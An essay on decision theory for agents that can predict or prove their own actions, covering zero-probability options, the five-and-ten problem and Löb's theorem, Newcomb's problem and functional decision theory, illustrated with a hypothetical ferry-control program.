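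The captain's conditional probabilities can also imply a probability for his own act. Suppose a harbour master forecasts each morning whether the captain will stay. The captain thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecast was "stay" if he stays, and a 20% chance if he sails. He also thinks he is 80% likely to stay if the forecast is "stay", and 20% likely otherwise. Call the probability of staying *p* and the probability of the forecast "stay" *q*. Then *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*q* and *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which are both true only if *p* and *q* are 0.5. Rabinowicz gives the general form of these equations, and Levi accepts the drastic consequence that some well-known problems about predictors are not proper decision problems.

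This harms evidential decision theory most directly. Without a probability for staying, we can't calculate the ratio, and the same is now true for sailing. Hájek's paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) warns that such gaps in probability would threaten the ratio definition, the usual rule for learning from evidence, and decision theory itself. If Spohn and Levi were right, a gap would appear every time someone deliberated rationally.

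In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) think these disagreements are largely about terms or depend on which model of an agent is assumed. That seems plausible for a simple program. A programmer could give the ferry one module that forecasts its actions and another that compares those actions without using the forecast. Both sides could agree on how this program works and still disagree about whether "the agent" has a probability for staying.

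### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

We can start with conditional probabilities instead of defining them by the ratio, and require them to match the ratio only where the divisor is above zero. Rabinowicz mentions a rule of this kind for agents that need the probability of a consequence given an act of probability zero.

Some conditional probabilities seem obvious even where the ratio is undefined. The earlier program, which reads the wind speed, returns "stay" only at exactly 20 knots. The probability that it returns "stay" is zero, but given that it does, the wind is certainly blowing at 20 knots. We know this from the program's rule, without calculating a ratio.

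Staying can now have a value on a calm morning, but the new rule doesn't determine it. One program might assign probability 1 to a dry deck if the ferry stays, which gives staying a value of 4. Another might put the chance of a flood at 0.9, which gives −17.6. Both could assign the same probability to everything that might actually happen, because a conditional probability doesn't have to match any ratio when the divisor is zero. In the wind example, the program's rule supplied the missing number. On a calm morning, the rule gives "sail", so it can't also determine what to expect if the ferry stays.

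### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory also doesn't use the ratio. It uses how probable each outcome would be if the agent took the action, rather than how probable the outcome is given that the agent takes it. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz illustrates the difference with Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason to hire it, because hiring it wouldn't make him rich.

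Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to do the calculation, which is to intervene on the action in a causal diagram and trace the effects. On the ferry, we cut the links from the program and the fault to the action, and set the action to "stay". The chance of a flood is then the chance of a fault that floods the deck, 0.9*e*, so staying is worth 4 − 21.6*e*. This figure does approach 4 as *e* shrinks, and it is exactly 4 at *e* = 0.

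The method needs a diagram in which the action is a single item. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors and no separate item called "the action". We could leave out the transistors, but then we might miss effects that depend on them. For example, an action that takes more computing could make the machine overheat.

We also have to say why the agent would have taken the action it rejected. The 2019 blog post *Why would you do that?* describes someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If we suppose she goes to the edge because her fears and wishes are different, the walk may look pleasant, and the theory would wrongly recommend it to someone who is frightened. If we suppose her fears and wishes are the same and she goes because of a glitch in her brain, she would probably turn round at once and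 see a doctor. Neither case seems to be what we mean when we ask how good it would be to go.

The same choice arises for the ferry. If we suppose that it stays because staying scored 12, we have changed the preferences we were meant to use. If we keep the scores and suppose a glitch, we have to keep that supposition from also implying a flooded deck. A reader of the post suggests holding certain facts fixed in such suppositions, including that people act for reasons that continue to motivate them. The post's author asks what this would mean for someone who has no reason at all to approach the cliff and couldn't say why she was going if asked.

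### Virtual options

Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* proposes changing what the agent evaluates. He notes that we are rarely certain we can perform an ordinary action, since someone who decides to raise her arm might turn out to be paralysed. If "I raise my arm" counts as an option, its value goes up because it rules out paralysis. But wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arm. Here too, what would have to be true for an action to happen makes the action's value misleading.

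He therefore suggests representing each decision by a "virtual" proposition, a label that describes nothing in the world. In his example, a robot's system of probabilities has a label for each signal that its processor can send to its motors. The label is logically independent of every ordinary statement, including "the robot moves left" and "a current flows down this wire". The robot learns from experience what usually follows when it chooses the label. It might find that after choosing one label it moves left 80% of the time and stays where it is 20% of the time, and it can revise these figures if the floor is slippery.

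The ferry program could have labels A, B and C for the signals that normally make it sail, stay and scuttle. It could learn from storms that B tightens the mooring lines. Schwarz adds in *The Mystery of Agency* that it may be best to store what a command leads to but nothing about what would cause the robot to choose it. If the ferry program did this, it would have no entry connecting B with computer faults and would not arrive at −17.6.

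But new labels alone don't remove the zero. If the program is certain that the ferry will sail, and B nearly always keeps it in harbour, then B must have probability zero too, or there would be some chance of staying. The ratio therefore fails for B as it did for "stay". The proposal can still give B a value if the program stores its conditional probabilities directly. Robots often do this with a transition model, which records what tends to follow each command in each situation. So virtual options still need conditional probabilities that don't come from a ratio, but they give the program a way to learn them.

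Schwarz acknowledges a problem with agents that can't choose one of their labels. Suppose a demon watches someone's brain and will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. She still has a label for turning left, although she can't choose it. Schwarz responds by limiting decision theory to agents that control all their decisions, and admits that this excludes possible counterexamples. An agent who merely suspects there is such a demon is also hard to account for. If the demon would strike before she could decide, then supposing that she has decided to turn left rules the demon out, so the danger never counts against turning left.

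He also calls these options fictions. When a robot chooses a label, its processor sends a signal down a wire, and that signal has causes like any other event. He thinks we may have to treat the options as real anyway, because a model of ourselves as purely physical systems would be more accurate but much harder to use. A ferry program with access to its own code would then treat B as available while storing instructions that exclude it on a calm morning. This causes a problem only if the program reasons from those instructions while it is still comparing A, B and C.

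## When a program can prove what it will do

Instead of using probabilities, a program with access to its own code could try to prove what each action leads to, then take the action with the best proved result. This doesn't require dividing by an action's probability, so an action that the program is certain not to take no longer has an undefined value. But it can have too many values, because a program that can prove it won't stay in harbour can also prove that staying leads to any result.

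### Conditionals with a false first part

Logicians usually treat "if P, then Q" as a material conditional, written P → Q. It is false only when P is true and Q is false:

| P | Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. This works well in mathematics, where "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" should hold for every whole number, including 3, which isn't divisible by 4. But it gives strange results for actions. When a ferry sails, "if the ferry stays, the mooring lines hold" and "if the ferry stays, the mooring lines break" are both true. Similarly, if a program takes a ten-dollar bill when it could have taken a five, then "if I take the five, I get a million dollars" and "if I take the five, I get nothing" are both true of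 it.

The same thing happens with proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. If it proves that P is false, it also proves P → Q for every Q. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

### The five-and-ten problem

One might expect these odd conditionals to do no harm, since they concern only actions that the program doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program for which they do. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. A second program, which we can call the payout program, returns 5 if the first program takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. Each program can refer to the other's code and to its own. The choosing program works as follows:

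1. Spend some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If this program searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, although it seems that it should take the 10. The code of the payout program implies that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10.

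### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The theorem says that if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □P standing for "there is a proof of P", this is

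□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, even a good formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This may be surprising, since a proof is supposed to establish that something is true. But if the system could prove this for "0 = 1", for example, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs like this:

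1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the program finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes 5.
3. The payout program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The program doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, as a material conditional with a false first part.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
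6. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.
7. The program finds that proof and takes 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true because the program takes 5, gets 5 and never takes 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The program doesn't take the 10 because it has proved that doing so yields 0, and it can prove this only because it doesn't take the 10. Searching for longer doesn't correct the mistake, and a program that stopped searching before it found the proof would have taken the 10.

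### Which details of the search matter

The program above takes 10 by default and takes 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, so the argument doesn't work equally well in the other direction. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here, and suggest a program that accepts any proof about what the two actions yield and takes the better action. The result then depends on which proofs the program finds first.

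*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out this dependence for a similar program. UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that such programs were meant to make precise. For each action, the program goes through a list of amounts and keeps the first it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest amount. The program has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given statement has a proof.

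Suppose there is a proof that this program takes 5. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take 10, and therefore a proof of "if it takes 10, it gets 0". There is also a genuine proof of "if it takes 10, it gets 10", and the program keeps whichever amount comes first on its list. Concluding that it will keep 0 requires knowing that it checks 0 before 10. Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the step that can fail, and concludes that it can be dangerous for such a program to have information about the order of its own search.

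Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem if the program takes 10 whenever the amounts are equal:

| Amount checked first for 5 | Amount checked first for 10 | Amount kept for 5 | Amount kept for 10 | Program takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In each line, the program is right about the action it takes and wrong about the other. The error costs it money only in the top line. In the middle line, it would also end up with 5 if it took 5 whenever the amounts were equal. In the bottom line, it gets 10 either way. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible amount for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the actions pay.

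Checking short proofs first helps in the simple problem because the genuine proofs are very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains why this isn't reliable. Adding a long calculation to the part of the payout program that returns 10 makes the genuine proof longer, because it has to include the steps of that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't need to include them and stays about the same length, so a program that checks short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

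The same post describes a program that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and acts on it. A second program can use Löb's theorem to supply a spurious but valid proof that the worse action is best, so checking proofs for errors doesn't protect the first program.

### Taking any action the program proves it will not take

The best-known remedy is to have the program look for proofs that it won't take some action before it compares anything. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev (2011) calls this "playing chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Vladimir Nesov, who shares credit for the model, comments that he had earlier put the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

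If the formal system proved that the program doesn't take 10, the new rule would make the program take 10, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only true statements can't prove this. It can't prove "if I take 10, I get 0" either, because the payout program's code already gives a proof of "if I take 10, I get 10", and the two statements together imply that the program doesn't take 10.

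The program is still deterministic, but Slepnev describes its determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach". Someone who assumes that the formal system proves only true statements can work out that the program takes the ten rather than the five. The system can't prove that assumption about itself, so the program can't reach the same conclusion while it is choosing.

On the ferry, this rule would make the program scuttle the ship as soon as it proved that it wouldn't. If its axioms are reliable, the program never finds such a proof. But if someone had added a false axiom by mistake, it might find one and open the valves, so the rule makes the ferry's safety depend on the axioms.

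Benson-Tilsen has other doubts. The program seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that a program able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only make the action's probability infinitely small.

### Conditionals that look false but do no harm

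A program can also get the effect of this rule without containing it. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which Slepnev posted as cousin_it (2017), describes a program that lists every provable statement about what each action leads to, then takes the action with the best outcome on the list. If the program could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best possible outcome, so it would take it.

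Benja Fallenstein commented on the post that this doesn't remove spurious conditionals altogether. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the program takes 10 whenever two actions are tied. It can always prove that taking 10 yields 10, and no outcome is better, so it can prove that it will take 10. It can then prove "if I take 5, I get 10". This looks false, but it leads only to a tie, which the program breaks by taking 10.

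Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the program either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals. Another reader concluded that only the "malignant" ones need to be eliminated. A program can therefore choose well even if its figure for an action it rejects is completely wrong, as long as the error never leads it to choose a worse action.

Soares and Fallenstein examine a similar method that starts with the best outcome and looks for any action that provably leads to it. The method is safe when it evaluates the program that is using it, but it can fail for other programs. In their example, a program always returns "Low", which yields 1, while "Med" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. One can easily prove that the program doesn't return "Med", and therefore that if it did, it would get 3. If the method checks "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the best action.

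The method could give even worse advice to the specialised ferry program, "return sail". Because this program provably never scuttles the ship, the method can prove that scuttling, the worst action, would score 10, as much as the best action. It then recommends scuttling if it checks that action first. A similar proof caused the error in the five-and-ten problem, where proving that the program wouldn't take the ten made the ten look worthless.

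One could reply that it makes no sense to ask what is best for a program that considers nothing. Soares and Fallenstein raise this possibility themselves when they ask how complex an algorithm must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one.

### Limits on length and on self-knowledge

No real computer has a halting oracle, so a practical program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. One could choose a limit that is long enough to find the genuine proofs but too short to find the spurious ones. Slepnev objects that such a limit is a "magic constant", because nothing in the payout program determines what it should be.

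*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), whose author had rediscovered Nesov's rule, avoids this problem by letting the limit depend on the search. For each action, the program searches proofs in order of length for one that states the action's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. Suppose the shortest proof of the payoff has length *n*. Then no proof of length *n* or less can show that the program won't take the action, because the program would find that proof and take the action, making the formal system inconsistent. The program therefore finds the payoff before it could use the principle of explosion.

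The post also offers a joke version for people, in which anyone in a park who concludes "I definitely would not jump into the lake" has to jump in at once. Its serious purpose is to stop people from dismissing the supposition before they work out what would follow from it.

This rules out only some spurious proofs, those that rely on "I won't take this action". *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a program with two actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and 0 if it isn't. The program takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

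Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 appears to be worth 10. Suppose the program took it. Peano arithmetic would then prove that the program takes action 1 and that action 1 yields 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, it can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the program takes action 1, it gets 0". Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program won't take action 1, so we can't dismiss the conditional on the grounds that its first part is provably false. The post argues that we should still trust our intuition that the action wouldn't really have yielded 0.

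Making the program less certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that a program that is 95% sure can still go through the same spurious reasoning within that 95%.

A more direct remedy is to work out each action's value without using information about what the program will choose. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* moves toward this by arguing that we can't judge a choice to be good by inferring its value from the fact that we made it. In the five-and-ten problem, we can easily do this by leaving a blank where the payout program refers to the chooser, then working out what it pays *any* program that takes the ten. It pays 10, and since some programs do take the ten, the first part of the conditional isn't always false.

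Benson-Tilsen agrees that this approach gives correct values, but the paper doesn't use it because its goal is to understand programs that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. If the payout depended on a copy written in different code, filling in one blank would change the chooser but not the copy. Somebody would have to find every copy first, because a description of the world doesn't identify which parts of it are copies.

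### Passing over an option because of a proof

The five-and-ten problem makes it harder to argue that an action isn't an option if the program is certain not to take it. Taking the ten is impossible for that program in the same sense that staying in harbour is impossible for the ferry on a calm morning. But the program passes over the ten because of a proof that taking it yields nothing, not because the ten is a bad choice. That proof relies on the program not taking the ten. If we say the ten was never an option, we must also say the program took the best option it had, and then we can't explain what is wrong with its design.

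A defender of the argument could answer that the programmer made the mistake. The programmer could have written a program that takes the ten, so the ten was an option for the programmer but not for the program. This answer is consistent, and it resembles Demski and Garrabrant's description of the view from outside, where we state a problem, try one agent in it and replace it with another if it does badly. They add that the program has no such view of itself and still needs some way to find out what the ten is worth.

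A broader objection is that a badly designed proof search shows nothing about options in general, just as a calculator with a faulty "7" key doesn't cast doubt on arithmetic. The program takes the five only if it searches long enough and in an unlucky order, and a small change to its code makes it take the ten. People have no trouble with the problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take the ten might believe something absurd about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind", but would still see that it was the worse choice.

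The objection is right that the example doesn't show whether untaken actions are options. A spurious proof depends on details of the search, so the example also doesn't show that programs which know their own code must choose badly. But the fault is less like a malfunction than it seems, because the program makes no error in logic and a programmer could introduce the problem by accident, for instance by having the program check short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it shows how unclear the consequences of an untaken action are, even when everything about the world is known and the task is only to pick the larger sum. They say they aren't concerned that future machines will get stuck after predicting their own actions.

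The ferry program avoids the difficulty because its programmer wrote down a score of 4 for staying in calm weather. The ferry doesn't stay on a calm morning, so "if the ferry stays, it scores 4" and "if the ferry stays, it scores 1,000" are both true as material conditionals. The programmer chose 4 by thinking about mooring lines and lost fares, and so must have meant something else by "if".

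## What to change when supposing that a program chose differently

To score staying in harbour on a calm morning, the programmer had to imagine the ferry staying there. But the ferry's program has the function *f*, its input is "calm", and *f*(calm) is "sail", so the ferry sails unless something fails between the computer and the mooring lines. Anyone who imagines it staying has to suppose that something true is false, and the value of staying can depend on which truth they change.

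### What could give way

The simplest change is to the input. The ferry stays in port when there is a storm, so we can suppose there is a storm and leave the program and its function alone. This involves no contradiction, but it gives us the value of staying in port during a storm, and we wanted the value of staying in calm weather.

We could keep the calm weather and suppose a different program. Of the nine functions possible with these inputs and actions, three return "stay" for "calm", and many programs compute each one. We have to pick one of these programs, and perhaps explain why the company installed it. If we suppose that the company had heard of a mine outside the harbour, staying looks wise only because we added the mine to the situation.

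Another possibility is to cut the link between the program and the action, so that the program returns "sail" but the ferry stays. The weather, the code and the calculation remain the same, and so does anything else that depends on the program's output. Suppose the company runs a copy of the program in its office every morning to produce the timetable. If the link is cut only on the ferry, the timetable lists a sailing but the ferry stays in harbour.

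On a real ferry, the link consists of wires and motors. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the link can fail only if something was different beforehand or a law didn't hold. So we may also have to change the past or the laws.

Finally, we could keep all of this and suppose that *f*(calm) is "stay", though this is as impossible as 2 + 3 = 6. The ferry then stays and the timetable matches, because both depend on the same calculation.

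| What gives way | What we keep | What we lose |
|---|---|---|
| The input | the program and its function | the calm weather we were asking about |
| The program | the input | the actual code, and perhaps the reasons for installing it |
| The link to the action | the weather, the code and the calculation | the match between the ferry's action and other uses of the output |
| The past or the laws | whichever of the two we don't change | an accurate history or accurate physics |
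| Mathematics | the code, the input and the link | consistency |

People often imagine alternatives without noticing that they are choosing what to change. The forum post *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* suggests that they change one item in a mental picture and work out the rest again. To ask how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain, they switch the weather from "sunny" to "rainy". No single physical change corresponds to this switch. For example, if a rain cloud replaced a block of clear air, its sudden appearance would alarm the picnickers, which would not happen at an ordinary rainy picnic.

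The post also discusses what it means to suppose that Mr Smith had won the last election. If we change only the final count, somebody may discover a counting error. If we change the votes too, people will be surprised at how they voted. If we also change their opinions, we have to decide what changed them. The ferry's programmer could ignore such questions because why the ferry stayed made no difference to the score.

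### Newcomb's problem

What we change matters more when something besides the action depends on the choice. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take both boxes or only box B.

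A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what the player will do. If she predicted that the player would leave box A behind, she put the million in box B. Otherwise she left box B empty. She has now gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

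Suppose we tie the prediction to the choice, so that whatever the player does, the predictor has a 99% chance of having foreseen it. The expected amounts are then:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Suppose we hold the prediction fixed. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

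In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes a related argument for taking both boxes. If the player could see into box B, they would want both boxes whether B was full or empty. Since they already know this, it seems they should take both without looking.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. They disagree because one holds the prediction's accuracy fixed and the other holds the prediction itself fixed. We face the same choice when someone calls heads and the coin lands tails. If we hold the coin's landing fixed, a call of tails would have been right. If we hold fixed that the call was wrong, a call of tails would have made the coin land heads, which is absurd. Holding the predictor's accuracy fixed seems less absurd, because she based her prediction on studying how the player decides.

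Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking one box, unless the player is already certain of taking both, in which case one-boxing has probability zero. Causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed and recommends taking both.

### The action, the machinery or the algorithm

If the player is a program, the predictor might run a copy of it to predict its choice, as the ferry company does for its timetable. Salamon compares three places where a program could intervene in a causal diagram of its own situation.

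The program could intervene on its action. The diagram then has no arrow from the action to box B, so the box's contents stay the same and the program takes both boxes. Salamon identifies this with causal decision theory.

The program could intervene on its machinery, the physical circuits between what it senses and what it does. These circuits cause the action, and because the predictor examined them, they also cause her prediction. If the circuits made the program take one box, she would have found that out and filled box B, so the program takes one box.

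The program could also intervene on the output of its algorithm, the abstract calculation that the circuits carry out. This calculation has its own node in the diagram, with arrows to the action and to the prediction. The program again takes one box.

To distinguish the last two methods, we need a case in which nobody examines the machinery. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players are two computers that run the same algorithm and have no contact with each other.

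| Where the program intervenes | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | takes both boxes | defects |
| Its machinery | takes one box | defects |
| Its algorithm's output | takes one box | cooperates |

Changing one computer's circuits doesn't affect the choice made in the other room, so defecting earns $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the other player chooses. Changing the algorithm's output changes both choices, so cooperating earns $1,000,000 and defecting earns $1,000.

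Intervening on the machinery supposes nothing impossible, since a computer could have had different circuits. But it leaves out any connection that comes only from two computers performing the same calculation. Intervening on the algorithm's output includes that connection, but requires supposing that a calculation had a different result.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares base a general theory, functional decision theory, on this last kind of intervention. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

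The theory relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and neither has ever affected the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

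Let *V* be the value of the outcome, and let do(…) stand for an intervention in a causal diagram. Leaving aside observations, causal decision theory recommends the action *a* that gives the highest expected value of

*V* given do(action = *a*).

Functional decision theory replaces this with

*V* given do(*F*(*x*) = *a*),

where *F* is the agent's decision function and *x* is the input it has received. The diagram must include arrows from *F*(*x*) to everything that depends on it, such as the agent's action and a prediction of that action.

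In Newcomb's problem, setting the function's output to "one box" makes the player take one box and gives a 99% chance that box B is full. Setting it to "both" makes that chance 1%. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so the player takes one box. The prediction and the action depend on the same function, so no signal has to travel back in time.

A player who follows this reasoning can be 99% sure that box B is full, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the player still shouldn't expect to gain by changing their mind and taking both boxes. To consider taking both, they say, the player has to suppose that the function returned "both", and under that supposition box B is probably empty.

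They also use the calculators against the argument that taking two boxes is always worth $1,000 more. They say that holding the prediction fixed while changing the action is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 although the sum is still 7,336. This need not persuade a defender of causal decision theory, because the money is already in the box or not, and under that theory we should hold the money fixed when we suppose a different action.

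Players who predictably take one box leave with more money on average. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the game rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could invent such a game, for example by paying only those who choose the first option in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds to what people choose, regardless of how they decide, and anyone can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box.

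A person following functional decision theory does not treat every correlation as a dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence of the lesion, so a person who applies evidential decision theory in a simple way won't smoke. Under functional decision theory, the person can smoke because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example badly confused, partly because the person has to decide without knowing their own desires, and include it mainly for its historical importance.

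The theory doesn't include a method for drawing the diagram. There are established methods for discovering causal relationships from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of none for discovering what depends on a function's output. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

A counterpossible is a counterfactual with an impossible supposition, such as "If *f*(calm) had been 'stay', the timetable would have shown it." Functional decision theory seems to need many of them. An agent that returns "one box" has to evaluate what would follow if the same function had returned "both" for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such statements the theory's "main drawback" compared with causal decision theory.

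Mathematicians already reason about impossible things. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of these assumptions is probably a contradiction.

A ferry program that has read its own code can easily work out that *f*(calm) is "sail". To consider choosing differently, it has to suppose the opposite of something it has proved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Functional decision theory prevents this by following the consequences of the supposition only along the arrows of a diagram, so its conclusions depend heavily on whether the diagram is drawn correctly.

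In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. He distinguishes two readings of "the agent's algorithm", which are like two readings of "the winning number" in a lottery. If 17 wins, "the winning number could have been even" is true if "the winning number" means whichever number wins, because 18 might have won, but false if the phrase is just another name for 17.

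In the same way, "the ferry's algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm the ferry has. On this reading, which philosophers call *de dicto*, the ferry's algorithm could have returned "stay" on a calm morning, because the company could have installed a different program. On the *de re* reading, the phrase names the particular function *f*, which could not have returned "stay" for "calm", because a function that did so would not be *f*.

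Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to yield the recommendations that defenders of functional decision theory want. If the player's algorithm, whichever one it is, had returned "one box", a predictor who had studied the player would probably have foreseen it. The *de dicto* reading also suits human players, who seldom know what algorithm they follow. Kocurek himself accepts causal decision theory and grants these recommendations only for the sake of argument.

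Given some modest assumptions, the two readings coincide for an agent that is certain it would still have the same function even if its algorithm had returned something else. People are rarely this certain, though Kocurek imagines someone becoming so after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. He finds it more reasonable to assume such certainty in artificial agents that can read their own source code. Since functional decision theory was developed with these agents in mind, its defenders can't avoid counterpossibles entirely.

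Kocurek reports a further difficulty that Schwarz raised. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. But if we suppose that a contradiction, "A and not A", is true, then A and "not A" each seem to have probability 1, so their probabilities add up to 2. An agent couldn't use such probabilities to calculate an expected value.

Kocurek replies that the calculation confuses two uses of "not", the theorist's and the agent's. Some logicians reject the principle that every statement is either true or false, and use "not" differently from most people. We can describe such a logician's beliefs with ordinary probabilities as long as we keep our "not" separate from theirs. Similarly, when an agent supposes that a contradiction is true, we can treat the agent as interpreting its words in an unusual way. The theorist's "not" keeps its usual meaning, so the probabilities of A and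 its negation still add up to 1.

So supposing that *f*(calm) is "stay" would mean considering an interpretation of the words that makes them true. Many interpretations do this. On one, "*f*" names a function that the timetable also uses, and on another it names a function that only the ferry uses. Kocurek acknowledges that the context must determine which interpretations are reasonable. His answer keeps the probabilities coherent, but it doesn't determine whether box B is full.

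### Supposing that the code was different

An agent can be certain of its code and still suppose that its code would have been different if it had acted differently. This would avoid the impossibility, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject a version of the idea in which an agent with the function *d* asks what would happen if it used some other function instead. Newcomb's predictor studied *d*, so if only the agent's function changes, her prediction no longer matches the agent's choice. To restore the match, we have to suppose that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* had behaved like the other function. Yudkowsky and Soares think this brings back the original problem.

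Leong thinks we can make the replacement consistently. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he distinguishes "raw counterfactuals", which are complete, consistent models, from "decision counterfactuals", which we make by surgery on a model. In the prisoner's dilemma, surgery can produce someone who is the defecting type up to the moment of decision and then inexplicably cooperates.

Surgery is convenient because we don't have to work out a different history for each action, and it often gives the same answer as if we had. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where a player who takes one box must have been a different sort of person yesterday, when the predictor was studying them. Functional decision theory comes closer, since it also changes the prediction, but Leong objects that it still supposes that a function has a value it doesn't have. He would replace *f* everywhere with a similar function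 *f*′ that does have the other value. The timetable would then use *f*′ as well, and we wouldn't be supposing anything impossible.

We still have to find every process that depends on *f*, which is what functional decision theory needed the diagram for. We also have to say how similar *f*′ must be to *f*, which Leong leaves open.

Taylor gives two ways to avoid the impossibility for a robot that has read its own code. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened, so that there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can still ask, for each action, whether the material conditional "if I take this action, this result follows" is true.

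Once the robot has acted, every such conditional about an action it didn't take is true, because its first part is false. An inspector who knows that the ferry sailed therefore can't use these conditionals to judge whether staying would have been better. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism, because people who know different things about the choice will evaluate it differently. A robot that becomes certain of its action too early can also be misled by spurious proofs, as in the five-and-ten problem.

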